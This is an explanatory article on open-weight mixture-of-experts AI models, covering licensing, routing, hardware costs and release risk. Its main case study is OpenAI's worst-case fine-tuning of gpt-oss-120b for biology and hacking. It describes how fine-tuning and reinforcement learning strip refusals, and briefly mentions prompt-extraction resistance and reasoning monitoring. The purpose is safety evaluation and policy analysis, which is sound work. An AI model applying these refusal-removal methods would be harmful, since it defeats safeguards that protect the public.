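# Open-weight frontier models: the debate over releasing large mixture-of-experts systems

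## What an open-weight mixture-of-experts model is

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Many of the best-known AI models, including Anthropic's Claude and most of OpenAI's GPT series, are closed. Their developers keep the parameters on their own computers, and users can reach the models only through an app or a programming interface. Meta, OpenAI and the French company Mistral AI have published some of their large language models, but the most capable open-weight models now come from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.AI. Nearly all the largest open-weight models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a model contains many sub-networks but uses only a few for each piece of text.

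Researchers, companies and governments disagree about whether developers should publish their strongest models. Once a model is published, a hospital, ministry or university can run and adapt it without asking the developer. So can criminals, and nobody can take the model back. Much of the argument depends on technical facts about the model's files, the hardware they need and the protections that stop working once the developer no longer runs the model.

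### Weights and what publishing them allows

A language model is a very long calculation. Software splits the input text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A stack of layers multiplies and adds these numbers, and the last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The layers multiply by numbers called weights, or parameters. The developer starts with random weights and adjusts them over trillions of tokens of text until the model predicts well. The weights then contain what the model has learned, and they are stored in ordinary computer files.

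These files take far more work to make than to copy. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger of the company's two open-weight models took 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips. The trained model is about 65 gigabytes (GB), which a 100-megabit-per-second connection can download in an hour and a half.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) traces both the benefits and the risks of publication to five properties: broader access, greater customisability, local use, the developer's inability to withdraw the model, and its inability to monitor what people do with it. Local use matters most where data are confidential, because a bank or hospital can run the model on its own machines and send nothing to a third party. Others rent general-purpose servers from a cloud company, or pay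 a specialised host that already runs the model. The original developer does not see the traffic by default in any of these cases.

Customisation mostly means fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, lists legal drafting, medical note-taking and minority languages as typical uses. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's refusals. Some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning through their interface, but they keep the weights and can inspect the training examples or end the service. With published weights, anyone can also share an altered copy.

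### Open source, and the kinds of licence

Companies and journalists often call these models "open source", but the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires more than weights. Under its Open Source AI Definition, people must be free to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. The developer must also provide the parameters, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer must describe data that it cannot lawfully share, but need not release them.

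Few large models come close to meeting this definition. For Mistral Large 3, published in December 2025, the European Open Source AI Index (2026) found downloadable weights and an open-source licence but no training code or data sheet. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the data recipe the definition requires. Some models are fully open, such as Pythia from the research group EleutherAI and OLMo from the institute Ai2. Researchers value them because they can use the data to trace where a bias came from or check whether test questions had leaked into the training text. The difference matters less for the safety debate, because an attacker who wants to run or alter a model needs the weights and the code to run it, but not the original training data.

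Licences vary independently of all this. Permissive licences, chiefly MIT and Apache 2.0, let people use, change, sell and redistribute the files as long as they keep the licence notice. Custom licences add conditions, which Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, sorts into revenue gates, branding rules and restrictions on use. A revenue gate requires large companies to negotiate a separate agreement. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3, for example, applies one to firms that sell access to the model and earn more than $20 million. Lambert, who builds open models at Ai2, adds that much of this has not come before a court. A licence can influence a company with lawyers and a reputation, but it does little against malicious users because, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, they can ignore it.

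### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

An ordinary, or "dense", language model uses every parameter to process each token. Each layer has an attention part, which relates a token to the tokens before it, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately and holds most of the parameters. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward part with several parallel ones, called experts, and adds a small router that chooses among them.

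Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, describe the version that Mistral AI used in its model Mixtral. A token arrives at the layer as a list of numbers, x. The router multiplies x by a small table of learned weights and so obtains one score for each expert. It keeps the k highest scores, with k = 2 in Mixtral, and discards the rest. A standard function, the softmax, turns the scores it has kept into shares that add up to 1. Only the chosen experts then process x, and the layer adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its share:

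output = g₁ · E₁(x) + g₂ · E₂(x) + … + gₙ · Eₙ(x)

Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ is its share. The share is zero for every expert outside the top k, so the computer can skip those experts.

For example, a layer might have four experts and run two of them for each token. If the router gives the experts scores of 2.0, 0.5, 1.0 and −1.0, the layer runs the first and third, which have the highest scores. The softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each of these two scores, which gives 7.39 and 2.72, and divides each result by their sum, 10.11. The first expert gets a share of 0.73 and the third gets 0.27. If the first expert returns (10, 2) and the third returns (2, 6), the layer's output is 0.73 × 10 + 0.27 × 2 ≈ 7.8 for the first number and 0.73 × 2 + 0.27 × 6 ≈ 3.1 for the second. The second and fourth experts don't run for this token, but they may run for the next one,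 when the scores will differ.

The router chooses experts separately for each token at every layer. gpt-oss-120b has 36 layers with 128 experts each and runs four per layer, so a single token uses 144 of 4,608 experts. Other designs use "expert choice" routing, in which each expert selects the tokens it will process, which spreads the work more evenly. *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reviews this method alongside the more familiar one.

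Developers therefore quote two sizes for these models. Total parameters are all the numbers in the model, and active parameters are those used for one token. Based on the dimensions in the paper, Mixtral 8x7B has 47 billion total parameters, fewer than the 56 billion its name suggests. One expert, counted through all 32 layers, has 5.6 billion parameters, so eight have 45.1 billion. The attention parts and the vocabulary tables, which all tokens share, add about 1.6 billion. A token uses two experts per layer plus the shared parts, or 13 billion parameters.

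An "expert" in a mixture-of-experts model does not necessarily specialize in a subject. Jiang and colleagues checked which experts Mixtral used for different kinds of text and found almost the same distribution for physics and mathematics papers, biology abstracts and philosophy. The patterns they did find followed syntax. For instance, the model repeatedly sent the indentation in computer code to the same experts. This was one early model with only eight experts per layer, and later designs may divide the work differently. Still, the finding is evidence against the idea that a developer could make a model safe by deleting its "virology expert" before release.

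### Memory, computation and who can run the largest models

To find how many bytes of memory a model's weights need, multiply the number of parameters by the bits used for each and divide by eight. At 8 bits, each parameter takes one byte. Mistral Large 3 has 675 billion parameters in total, 41 billion of them active, so its weights take up about 675 GB. Nvidia says its H200 data-centre chip has 141 GB of memory. Five of these chips hold 705 GB, which leaves only 30 GB for the text in progress. In practice, operators use a whole server of eight, and the model catalogue LLM Stats lists one server of H200s, or of the newer B200s, as sufficient for the 8-bit version.

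Quantisation reduces the memory a model needs by storing each parameter in fewer bits, with some loss of precision. Eight of the older H100 chips, with 80 GB each, hold 640 GB, which is slightly too little for Large 3 at 8 bits. At 4 bits the weights take up about 340 GB, so Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) offers a compressed version for a single server of eight H100s. OpenAI stored the experts in gpt-oss-120b, which make up over 90 per cent of its parameters, at 4.25 bits per parameter, and the model fits on one 80 GB chip. At 16 bits, a common precision in training, it would need about 234 GB and at least three such chips.

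| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share | Weights at 8 bits | Weights at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 47 billion | 13 billion | 28% | 47 GB | 24 GB |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 4.4% | 117 GB | 58 GB |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | 41 billion | 6.1% | 675 GB | 338 GB |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 52 billion | 5.2% | 1,000 GB | 500 GB |

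Large 4 has 52 billion active parameters, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026). When Mistral previewed the model, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) gave the figure as 49 billion.

Sparsity, the use of only a small share of the parameters at a time, does not reduce these memory figures, because any expert may be needed for the next token. In Mixtral's middle layers, the top-ranked expert stayed the same from one token to the next only about a quarter of the time, so a machine that kept only the current experts in fast memory would have to fetch others almost constantly. Owners can leave part of a model in slower memory or on disk, but the model then runs more slowly.

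The computation needed to process a token depends on the number of active parameters. Each one requires roughly one multiplication and one addition, so Large 3 needs about 82 billion operations per token, while a dense model of the same total size would need 1,350 billion, over sixteen times as many. The design also reduces the computation needed for training, which the European Union's AI Act uses as the basis for a legal threshold.

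Using only some of the weights for each token also makes the model faster, because to write a token for a single user, the chips must read every weight that the token uses. Eight H200s can together read about 38 terabytes per second, so reading the 41 GB of active weights in Large 3 takes around one thousandth of a second, against about eighteen thousandths for all 675 GB. Real systems fall well short of these limits, but the ratio explains why such large models can answer quickly. *GPT-OSS-20B* (2025), a benchmark study of OpenAI's smaller open-weight model of the same name, found that the model produced text faster and with less energy per token than two dense models of 32 and 34 billion parameters on one H100, though it took longer to begin its answer. The dense models were also larger in total, so sparsity accounts for only part of the difference.

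These costs favour operators with many users. The memory costs the same whether it serves one request a day or thousands a minute, and Jiang and colleagues note that mixture-of-experts models suit work in large batches, where each expert has enough tokens to process. For light use, paying a host by the token is therefore cheaper than keeping a server. Mistral AI listed its hosted Large 3 at $0.50 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens. A user who doesn't want to depend on a host has to accept either a large fixed cost or a weaker model. Mozilla put the best model that runs on one server ten points below the top of a widely used index of AI ability, and the best that runs on one chip twenty-three points below.

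Full fine-tuning takes more memory than running the model. A common method keeps about 16 bytes in memory for every parameter, because it stores the weights, corrections to them, and running averages of past corrections. For Large 3 that comes to 10.8 terabytes, or the memory of 77 H200 chips. Other methods need less. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), for example, leaves the published weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional numbers, so its memory use is much closer to that of running the model.

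Size thus gives some protection against misuse. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) make this point in the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.AI. They expect misuse of the very largest models to be concentrated among well-resourced groups, because serving and fine-tuning these models takes substantial computing power and skill. But they also note that one capable team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result. People without that skill can then download it and run it on a rented server.

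### Which safeguards are lost, and why release is final

Developers use two kinds of safeguards, built-in and hosted. Built-in safeguards are part of the model's weights. The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, or removes dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Hosted safeguards apply to a model that the developer runs, and include filtering what users send and what the model returns, checking users' identities, monitoring for suspicious patterns, and closing accounts.

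The developer's hosted safeguards do not apply when someone else runs the downloaded weights. A company that serves the model to its own customers can restore filters and monitoring, and OpenAI advises that some businesses will need to. An attacker running the model on a private server will leave them out. Marks that identify text or images as machine-made can be left out in the same way if the host has to add them.

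Anyone who has an open-weight model's files can change its built-in safeguards. Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can undo a trained refusal, and Tse and colleagues add that even harmless fine-tuning sometimes weakens safety training by accident. Restoring knowledge that a model never learned is harder than removing a refusal, so filtering training data has become a central hope for releasing models safely. Users also trick closed models into answering forbidden questions, and customers have overridden these models' refusals through the fine-tuning that developers sell. But the developer of a closed model can at least notice the misuse, correct the fault for everyone at once and block the offender.

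A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back afterwards. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes this as having "no undo button". Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete a model's page, which hinders many casual users, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But people who have already downloaded the weights can keep them and upload them elsewhere. The developer also cannot make anyone install a corrected version.

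Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3* (2025), the documentation page for the hosted version, gives 31 October 2026 as that version's deprecation date and directs users to Large 4. People who had downloaded the weights could keep using them as before. This permanence benefits researchers who want to repeat an old experiment and companies that have built a product on one version, and closed developers regularly take it away by retiring models. It also means that any test that might change the decision to release has to come before release, because a developer who discovers a dangerous ability a month later cannot recall the downloaded weights. Some developers have responded with staged release, in which they first offer a model through an interface they control and publish its weights later.

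### Marginal risk and capability lag

Kapoor and colleagues proposed judging releases by marginal risk, the extent to which an open model raises the risk of intentional misuse beyond what closed models and older technologies such as web search already make possible. By this measure, a published model can be capable of harm without making the world more dangerous. For example, if a model gives instructions for exploiting a software flaw, but equally good instructions are available from a search engine and several earlier models, the marginal risk is close to zero, no matter how harmful the instructions are.

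Their method has six steps. The assessor specifies the threat, including who the attacker is and what he wants; estimates the risk that exists without open models; examines the defences that exist without them; gathers evidence of the risk that publication adds; asks how hard it would be to defend against that added risk; and states the assumptions and uncertainties. When the group applied the method to studies of seven kinds of misuse, from scams to biological weapons, it found that most had left out some of the steps and could not show how much risk open models added. That finding dates from early 2024 and concerns research on models far weaker than today's. The method is still current, and developers now use the idea behind it to justify releases.

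Estimates of an open-weight model's marginal risk depend heavily on the baseline. A closed model may have a dangerous ability but restrict it with filters and identity checks. Assessors who count that ability as already available will find little marginal risk in an open-weight model that matches it. They will find more if they count only what an attacker can extract from the closed model. This second baseline seems sounder, because publishing a model's weights removes the safeguards that hosting provides. Existing open-weight models are a firmer baseline, but that baseline moves with each release. If every new model raised some risk by 5 per cent over its predecessor, ten releases would raise it by 63 per cent, though no single increase would have looked alarming. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises the same objection in general terms.

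Capability lag is the time an open-weight model takes to match an ability that a closed model has already shown. During the lag, defenders can learn from the closed model what open-weight models will later be able to do, and can repair software or tighten checks while the developer still controls access. A short lag leaves them less time and makes it less likely that an older open-weight model already offers the same ability. Estimates depend on the benchmarks and the models compared. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a lag of "only several months", while Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the leading open-weight model 93 days behind on 3 December 2026.

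### From Mixtral to the models of late 2026

According to Mistral AI, its Mixtral was the best open-weight model in December 2023. Large 4 has about 21 times as many total parameters as Mixtral and four times as many active parameters, so the hardware needed to hold the company's best open-weight model has grown much faster than the computation needed for each word. Most of the dates below come from Lambert, and the rest come from developers' announcements or press reports.

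| Date | Model | Developer | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | Mistral AI (France) | 47 billion total parameters, under Apache 2.0 |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek (China) | The model from which DeepSeek developed R1 |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | Comparable to OpenAI's closed o1 on several benchmarks |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI (China) | 1 trillion total and 32 billion active parameters |
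| August 2025 | gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI (United States) | The company's first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019 |
| December 2025 | Mistral Large 3 | Mistral AI | 675 billion total parameters, under Apache 2.0 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Published under a custom licence |
| August 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Z.AI (China) | Weights published after a period of restricted access |
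| October 2026 | Mistral Large 4 | Mistral AI | 1 trillion total parameters; weights followed a three-week preview |
| By 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | The leading open-weight model in Raschka's comparison |

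## OpenAI's gpt-oss and its test of the worst case

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under the Apache 2.0 licence. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, though it had published the weights of other kinds of system, such as the speech recogniser Whisper. Before deciding to publish, OpenAI trained private copies of the larger model to be as capable as possible at dangerous tasks in biology and hacking, and measured their performance. This kind of test, called worst-case fine-tuning, shows a developer before release what other people could train the model to do.

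### Two delays and a release

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the plan to release an open-weight model on 31 March 2025. According to the AI news site ActuIA, he postponed the model in June because of an unexpected technical breakthrough. On 11 July, with the launch due the following week, he postponed it again to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. Gizmodo quoted him as saying that once weights are out, "they can't be pulled back". His colleague Aidan Clark likewise said that the model "can't be deprecated", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

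OpenAI presented the models in *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) as a complement to its hosted ones. They were meant for customers who want to keep data on their own machines, and for small organisations and emerging markets that can't afford closed models. OpenAI also wanted capable open-weight models to come from the United States. Goldman (2025) put the company's wish to stop being on the "wrong side of history" in the headline of *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, and added that OpenAI was still keeping its most valuable technology to itself.

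The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, came close to o4-mini, a closed OpenAI reasoning model from the same year, on most general tests, but it was worse at following its host's instructions. When users tried to extract a host's confidential instructions, gpt-oss-120b kept them secret in 83 per cent of cases, against 99 per cent for o4-mini. OpenAI conceded that a business may therefore be less able to prevent misuse by writing rules into those instructions, and suggested further fine-tuning. OpenAI also avoided training the model's written reasoning to look harmless, so that hosts could monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. It offered $500,000 in prizes to people who found new safety problems.

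### The threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for tracking AI abilities that could lead to severe harm. It covers three categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get otherwise, in creating a known biological threat. The level above is "Critical".

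The framework commits OpenAI to safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk from highly capable models. An open-weight model loses the safeguards OpenAI applies when it hosts a model itself, so the High threshold works more like a limit on what OpenAI can publish.

In biology, that ceiling was already close. In July 2025, weeks before gpt-oss, OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent, a closed system that can carry out tasks on the web, as High. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, praised OpenAI in *Risky Business* for taking this precaution without definitive evidence that the system was that dangerous. In cybersecurity and self-improvement, OpenAI judged all existing models to be well below High.

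Ordinary tests put gpt-oss-120b below the High threshold in every category. However, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that such tests miss the main danger. Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. But an attacker can retrain the model, and the original's refusal rate is then a poor guide to how the retrained version will behave.

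### How OpenAI built the worst case

Wallace and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train an existing one much further. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours, which would cost $4.2 million at an assumed price of $2 per hour, so a million dollars is a generous budget for additional training.

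The team used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, while its scores on general science questions held up. Other researchers had found the same for many open-weight models, and this result confirmed it for OpenAI's own safety training.

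They then trained separate versions for biology and cybersecurity. The biology version practised using a web browser and answering questions from public collections and experts. It also practised finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, because in early experiments the model had fallen furthest short of human experts at that task. The cybersecurity version practised on hacking puzzles. OpenAI published neither version and described the training only in outline. It did not train a version for self-improvement, because gpt-oss was far from High in that area and a little more training seemed unlikely to change that.

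The main closed comparison was o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High and which was its strongest reasoning model before ChatGPT Agent. For the biology tests, the team used a version of o3 without refusals to estimate the most an attacker could get from the public version by getting around its refusals. The open comparisons were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The team also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a product apparently based on R1, to see what a browser might add to an open-weight model.

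### What the biology tests found

OpenAI's four main biology tests measure knowledge and practical judgement, mostly through harmless questions on skills that an attacker would also need.

| Test | Task | Expert score | Result for the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | Write answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts, below o3, level with the other open models |
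| Tacit knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on things people mostly learn through experience | 63% for a strong individual, 80% for the experts' most common answer | Between the two expert scores, one point above o3 |
| ProtocolQA | Find the fault in a published laboratory procedure | 54% | Below the experts and o3, slightly above R1 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find the fault in an unpublished procedure | 36.4% | Below the experts and o3, clearly above the other open models |

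Testing only the released version would understate the model's ability. That version scored zero on the long-form questions because it refused to answer them. After the team removed the refusals, the model scored above the experts, so the released version must already have had most of the ability.

The two troubleshooting tests were much harder for the fine-tuned model, which scored below the experts on both, even after the extra practice. OpenAI created TroubleshootingBench for this study from 52 procedures that scientists had used in their own laboratories and that are not available online, so the model could not have memorised the answers. Taking the model's most common answer over many attempts did not help on the tests where the team tried it. OpenAI had earlier halved some of the biology-related training data, but this made no visible difference to the scores.

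SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than R1 with a browser. At that stage, gpt-oss looked like a modest advance on the best open-weight model. Moonshot AI then released Kimi K2 and Alibaba released Qwen3 Thinking, and OpenAI added both to its own comparisons. OpenAI concluded that no single open model was consistently ahead in biology, and that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what was already available.

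So the marginal risk was low partly because of timing. If OpenAI had published the same model before those two rivals appeared, its tests would have shown a larger gain over the open models already available.

### What the cybersecurity tests found

The team trained the cybersecurity version on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, competition puzzles that require breaking into a program or system to find a hidden piece of text. It blocked websites with published solutions and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. A challenge counted as solved if at least one of twelve attempts succeeded.

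Training improved the model's score on the professional challenges only slightly, by an amount small enough to be chance, and the model finished three percentage points below o3. OpenAI also tested both models on five simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack in several steps. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of them unaided.

Wallace and colleagues give a plausible explanation for why the cybersecurity results differed from those in biology, where most of the gains came from removing refusals and adding a browser. The original gpt-oss never refused the cybersecurity tasks, and the browser found something useful only 4 per cent of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses in long tasks, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively on long tasks, so a few hundred puzzles added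 little.

An attacker can also simply try again. To estimate how much that would help, the team fitted a curve of this form to its results:

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and α describes how much each new attempt differs from the earlier ones. If attempts are independent, α is 1, and a model with a 10 per cent chance per attempt would need 14 attempts for a 75 per cent chance of success. If the model tends to repeat its mistakes and α is 0.5, it would need about 170. For the professional challenges, the team estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach 75 per cent. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws on their own machine, but would risk discovery long before then when breaking into a live system.

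OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviewed all this and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field, even after fine-tuning with the company's best methods.

### What outside reviewers asked for and got

Before release, OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to criticise the method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 marked urgent. For example, it added the practice in finding laboratory errors and the test on unpublished procedures, and it reported separately which failures were due to refusals. It declined to run every test with a set-up in which the model generates several options and picks the best, because it expected little gain.

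METR's own account (2025) shows how narrow the review was. Recommendations had to be feasible within 14 working days. The first materials included transcripts from a fine-tuned o4-mini, on which OpenAI had tried the method, but none from gpt-oss. OpenAI did not ask METR whether to publish the weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve its post. METR says that OpenAI had it remove one reference to a confidential draft, but that its conclusions did not change.

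METR made 17 of the recommendations. Its table lists eight as implemented, while OpenAI counted nine. They disagreed mainly over METR's request for clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI replied that it makes these decisions through a "holistic process" based on test results, threats and available safeguards. When METR raised this again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not disclose them or its reasoning for them.

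This gap matters because much of the argument depends on o3. According to METR, o3 had already beaten expert baselines on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. The judgement that o3, and therefore gpt-oss, was below High seems to have depended heavily on the difficulty of finding faults in laboratory procedures. One reviewer recommended dropping ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly, but OpenAI kept it because no other test in the set provided the same information. o3 also fell short of the experts on TroubleshootingBench, which gives OpenAI's position some independent support. But without the thresholds, nobody outside the company can check how close either model came to High.

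### How far the argument reaches

The study gives good support to the limited claim that in August 2025, with the methods of that year, gpt-oss-120b added little to what attackers could already get from other open-weight models. OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival models for dangerous tasks, and it tested most of them without a browser. Their worst-case capabilities were therefore probably higher than their scores, so the comparison, if anything, overstated how much gpt-oss added.

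The comparison with o3 is weaker evidence, because attackers had only the public o3 and whatever answers they could get by circumventing its safeguards. A reviewer suggested counting a closed model's refusals as failures, which would have been closer to an attacker's real situation. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused its test questions, most of which were harmless, so this change would show little about how the models handle real malicious requests. That is probably true, but the study therefore did not measure how much an attacker gains from a model of nearly the same ability with no safeguards.

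A further difficulty is that the weights remain available while training methods improve. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some of the model's potential, because they used little training data and a simple set-up, and did not put back the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out before training. They did not expect dramatic gains from more of the same training, since gpt-oss had already had a great deal of it, but that reasoning does not cover methods invented later.

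However, once stronger open-weight models exist, an attacker with a better retraining method will usually apply it to one of them, where it will probably yield more, so improved retraining of gpt-oss adds little. Later progress in training is therefore a weaker objection to releasing gpt-oss than to using such a test in general, since the same uncertainty applies to each new model when it becomes the best one available.

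Better tools raise a similar problem. The browser noticeably helped the biology version, so the tools people connect to a model can matter as much as further training. Wallace and colleagues did not try dividing a task among several cooperating copies of the model, though they note that earlier researchers had got better results that way. Tools also make fine-tuning easier. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes how language models can help people retrain specialised biological models to undo their safeguards. Those are a different kind of model, but similar help with gpt-oss would let less skilled people do what OpenAI assumed would take an expert.

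OpenAI's imagined attacker also had limited resources. METR points out that a biology start-up might retrain gpt-oss on a large scale for legitimate reasons and publish the result, which others could then develop further. OpenAI had excluded such better-resourced actors from the scope of the review.

### Many small steps

The objection that small increases in risk add up over many releases is stronger when tests are noisy. Suppose a test can't reliably distinguish scores less than five points apart, and each new open-weight model scores three points higher than the last. Every developer could honestly report that its release made no clear difference, but after ten releases the score would have risen by 30 points. This was a practical concern for gpt-oss, because the margins of error on some tests were several points wide.

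Wallace and colleagues raise the objection themselves. They write that developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because a series of releases could reach High or Critical "even without any clear step change improvements". OpenAI therefore combines the comparison with a fixed limit. This is sound in principle, since a model that crosses the limit fails the test however many similar models exist. In practice, the limit applies only to OpenAI, which also decides how to interpret it. Other developers can use the comparison without adopting any limit, and a competitor that publishes a model above High changes what attackers can obtain whether or not OpenAI holds back.

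The team also wrote that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open-weight models might reach the High capability level. Developers would then need ways to prevent harmful fine-tuning, and societies would need stronger defences against biological and digital attacks.

### What has changed since

The 2025 scores are now mainly of historical interest. In April 2026, SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 with their biological content filters switched off. The model exceeded every human expert score on SecureBio's tests of expert knowledge. In September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its closed model Astra was its first to reach Critical in cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

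A score below OpenAI's best closed model, o3, was reassuring in 2025 because OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its High threshold. By late 2026, an open-weight model could be well behind Astra and still far above that threshold. A developer that repeated OpenAI's test today would have to rely on the threshold itself or on a comparison with other open-weight models.

Those models are now far more capable than gpt-oss. The fine-tuned version of gpt-oss roughly matched o3 in biology and was slightly worse at hacking, and OpenAI launched o3 in April 2025. Raschka estimates that the leading open-weight model on 3 December 2026 was about as capable as the best closed models had been at the start of September that year. That suggests it was more than sixteen months of progress ahead of the fine-tuned gpt-oss, though Raschka used general benchmarks, not tests of dangerous abilities.

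OpenAI does not seem to have followed gpt-oss with a larger open-weight model. The newest language models on its research release list in November 2026 were hosted models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra. In August, the company was still using gpt-oss-120b to demonstrate the speed of its own chip, in *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*.

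## Mistral Large 3 and Large 4: the European releases

Mistral AI has released much larger models than OpenAI's gpt-oss, with far less public testing. Mistral Large 3, from December 2025, has nearly six times as many total parameters as gpt-oss-120b, and Mistral Large 4, from October 2026, has more than eight times as many. Mistral defends these releases mainly by pointing to customers who don't want to depend on American or Chinese suppliers.

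### From Mixtral to restricted licences

Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023, according to Nolan's *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (2026). Mensch came from Google DeepMind and the other two from Meta. Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, later that year, and Mixtral 8x7B in December under the Apache 2.0 licence. The Decoder reported that the open-source community received Mixtral very well and that the model reliably handled prompts written for OpenAI's GPT-4 in The Decoder's own tests. Mistral had recently raised €385 million from investors led by Andreessen Horowitz and Lightspeed.

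Mistral's terms varied across its later flagship models. The first Mistral Large, released in February 2024, was closed. Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters, followed that July with downloadable weights. Mistral AI's documentation page, *Mistral Large 2.0*, lists the model under the company's own MRL licence, which permits research but requires a separate agreement for commercial use. Mistral retired the hosted version in March 2025.

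### Large 3 and its base weights

Mistral AI released Large 3 under Apache 2.0 on 2 December 2025, returning to that licence for its largest model. The company trained it from scratch on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips, and it was Mistral's first mixture-of-experts model since the Mixtral series. Large 3 has five and a half times as many total parameters as Large 2 but uses only a third as many for each token, 41 billion against 123 billion. The 41 billion includes the part that processes images; the language model alone uses 39 billion, according to Mistral AI's model card, *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*. Mistral also released three small dense models that day under the same licence, with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

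Large 3 was competitive with the best open-weight models and started in sixth place among them on LMArena, where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. That ranking gave little reason to expect a large marginal risk, but votes on everyday questions don't measure what a model could do after someone retrains it for biology or hacking. OpenAI had tried to measure that four months earlier.

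Mistral published base and instruct versions. A base model has learned only to continue text. Instruction tuning then teaches it to answer requests, and usually to refuse some of them. Base weights are useful to a company that wants to do its own tuning, because it can start without Mistral's choices about tone and behaviour. They also help an attacker a little, because a base model has no refusal training to undo, although the attacker has to teach it to follow instructions first.

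Mistral's announcement of Large 3 included no safety results, such as refusal rates or tests of dangerous knowledge, and did not mention outside testing or attempts to fine-tune the model for harm. It gave far less safety information than OpenAI's study. The announcement refers customers to an "AI Governance Hub" for technical documentation, so the company may have published more there.

### The charge of "open-washing"

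On the day of the release, Liesenfeld (2025), writing for the European Open Source AI Index, accused Mistral of "open-washing", meaning presenting a model with published weights as if it were open source. Mistral had written of "open-sourcing" its models, but the index found no documentation of Large 3's training data.

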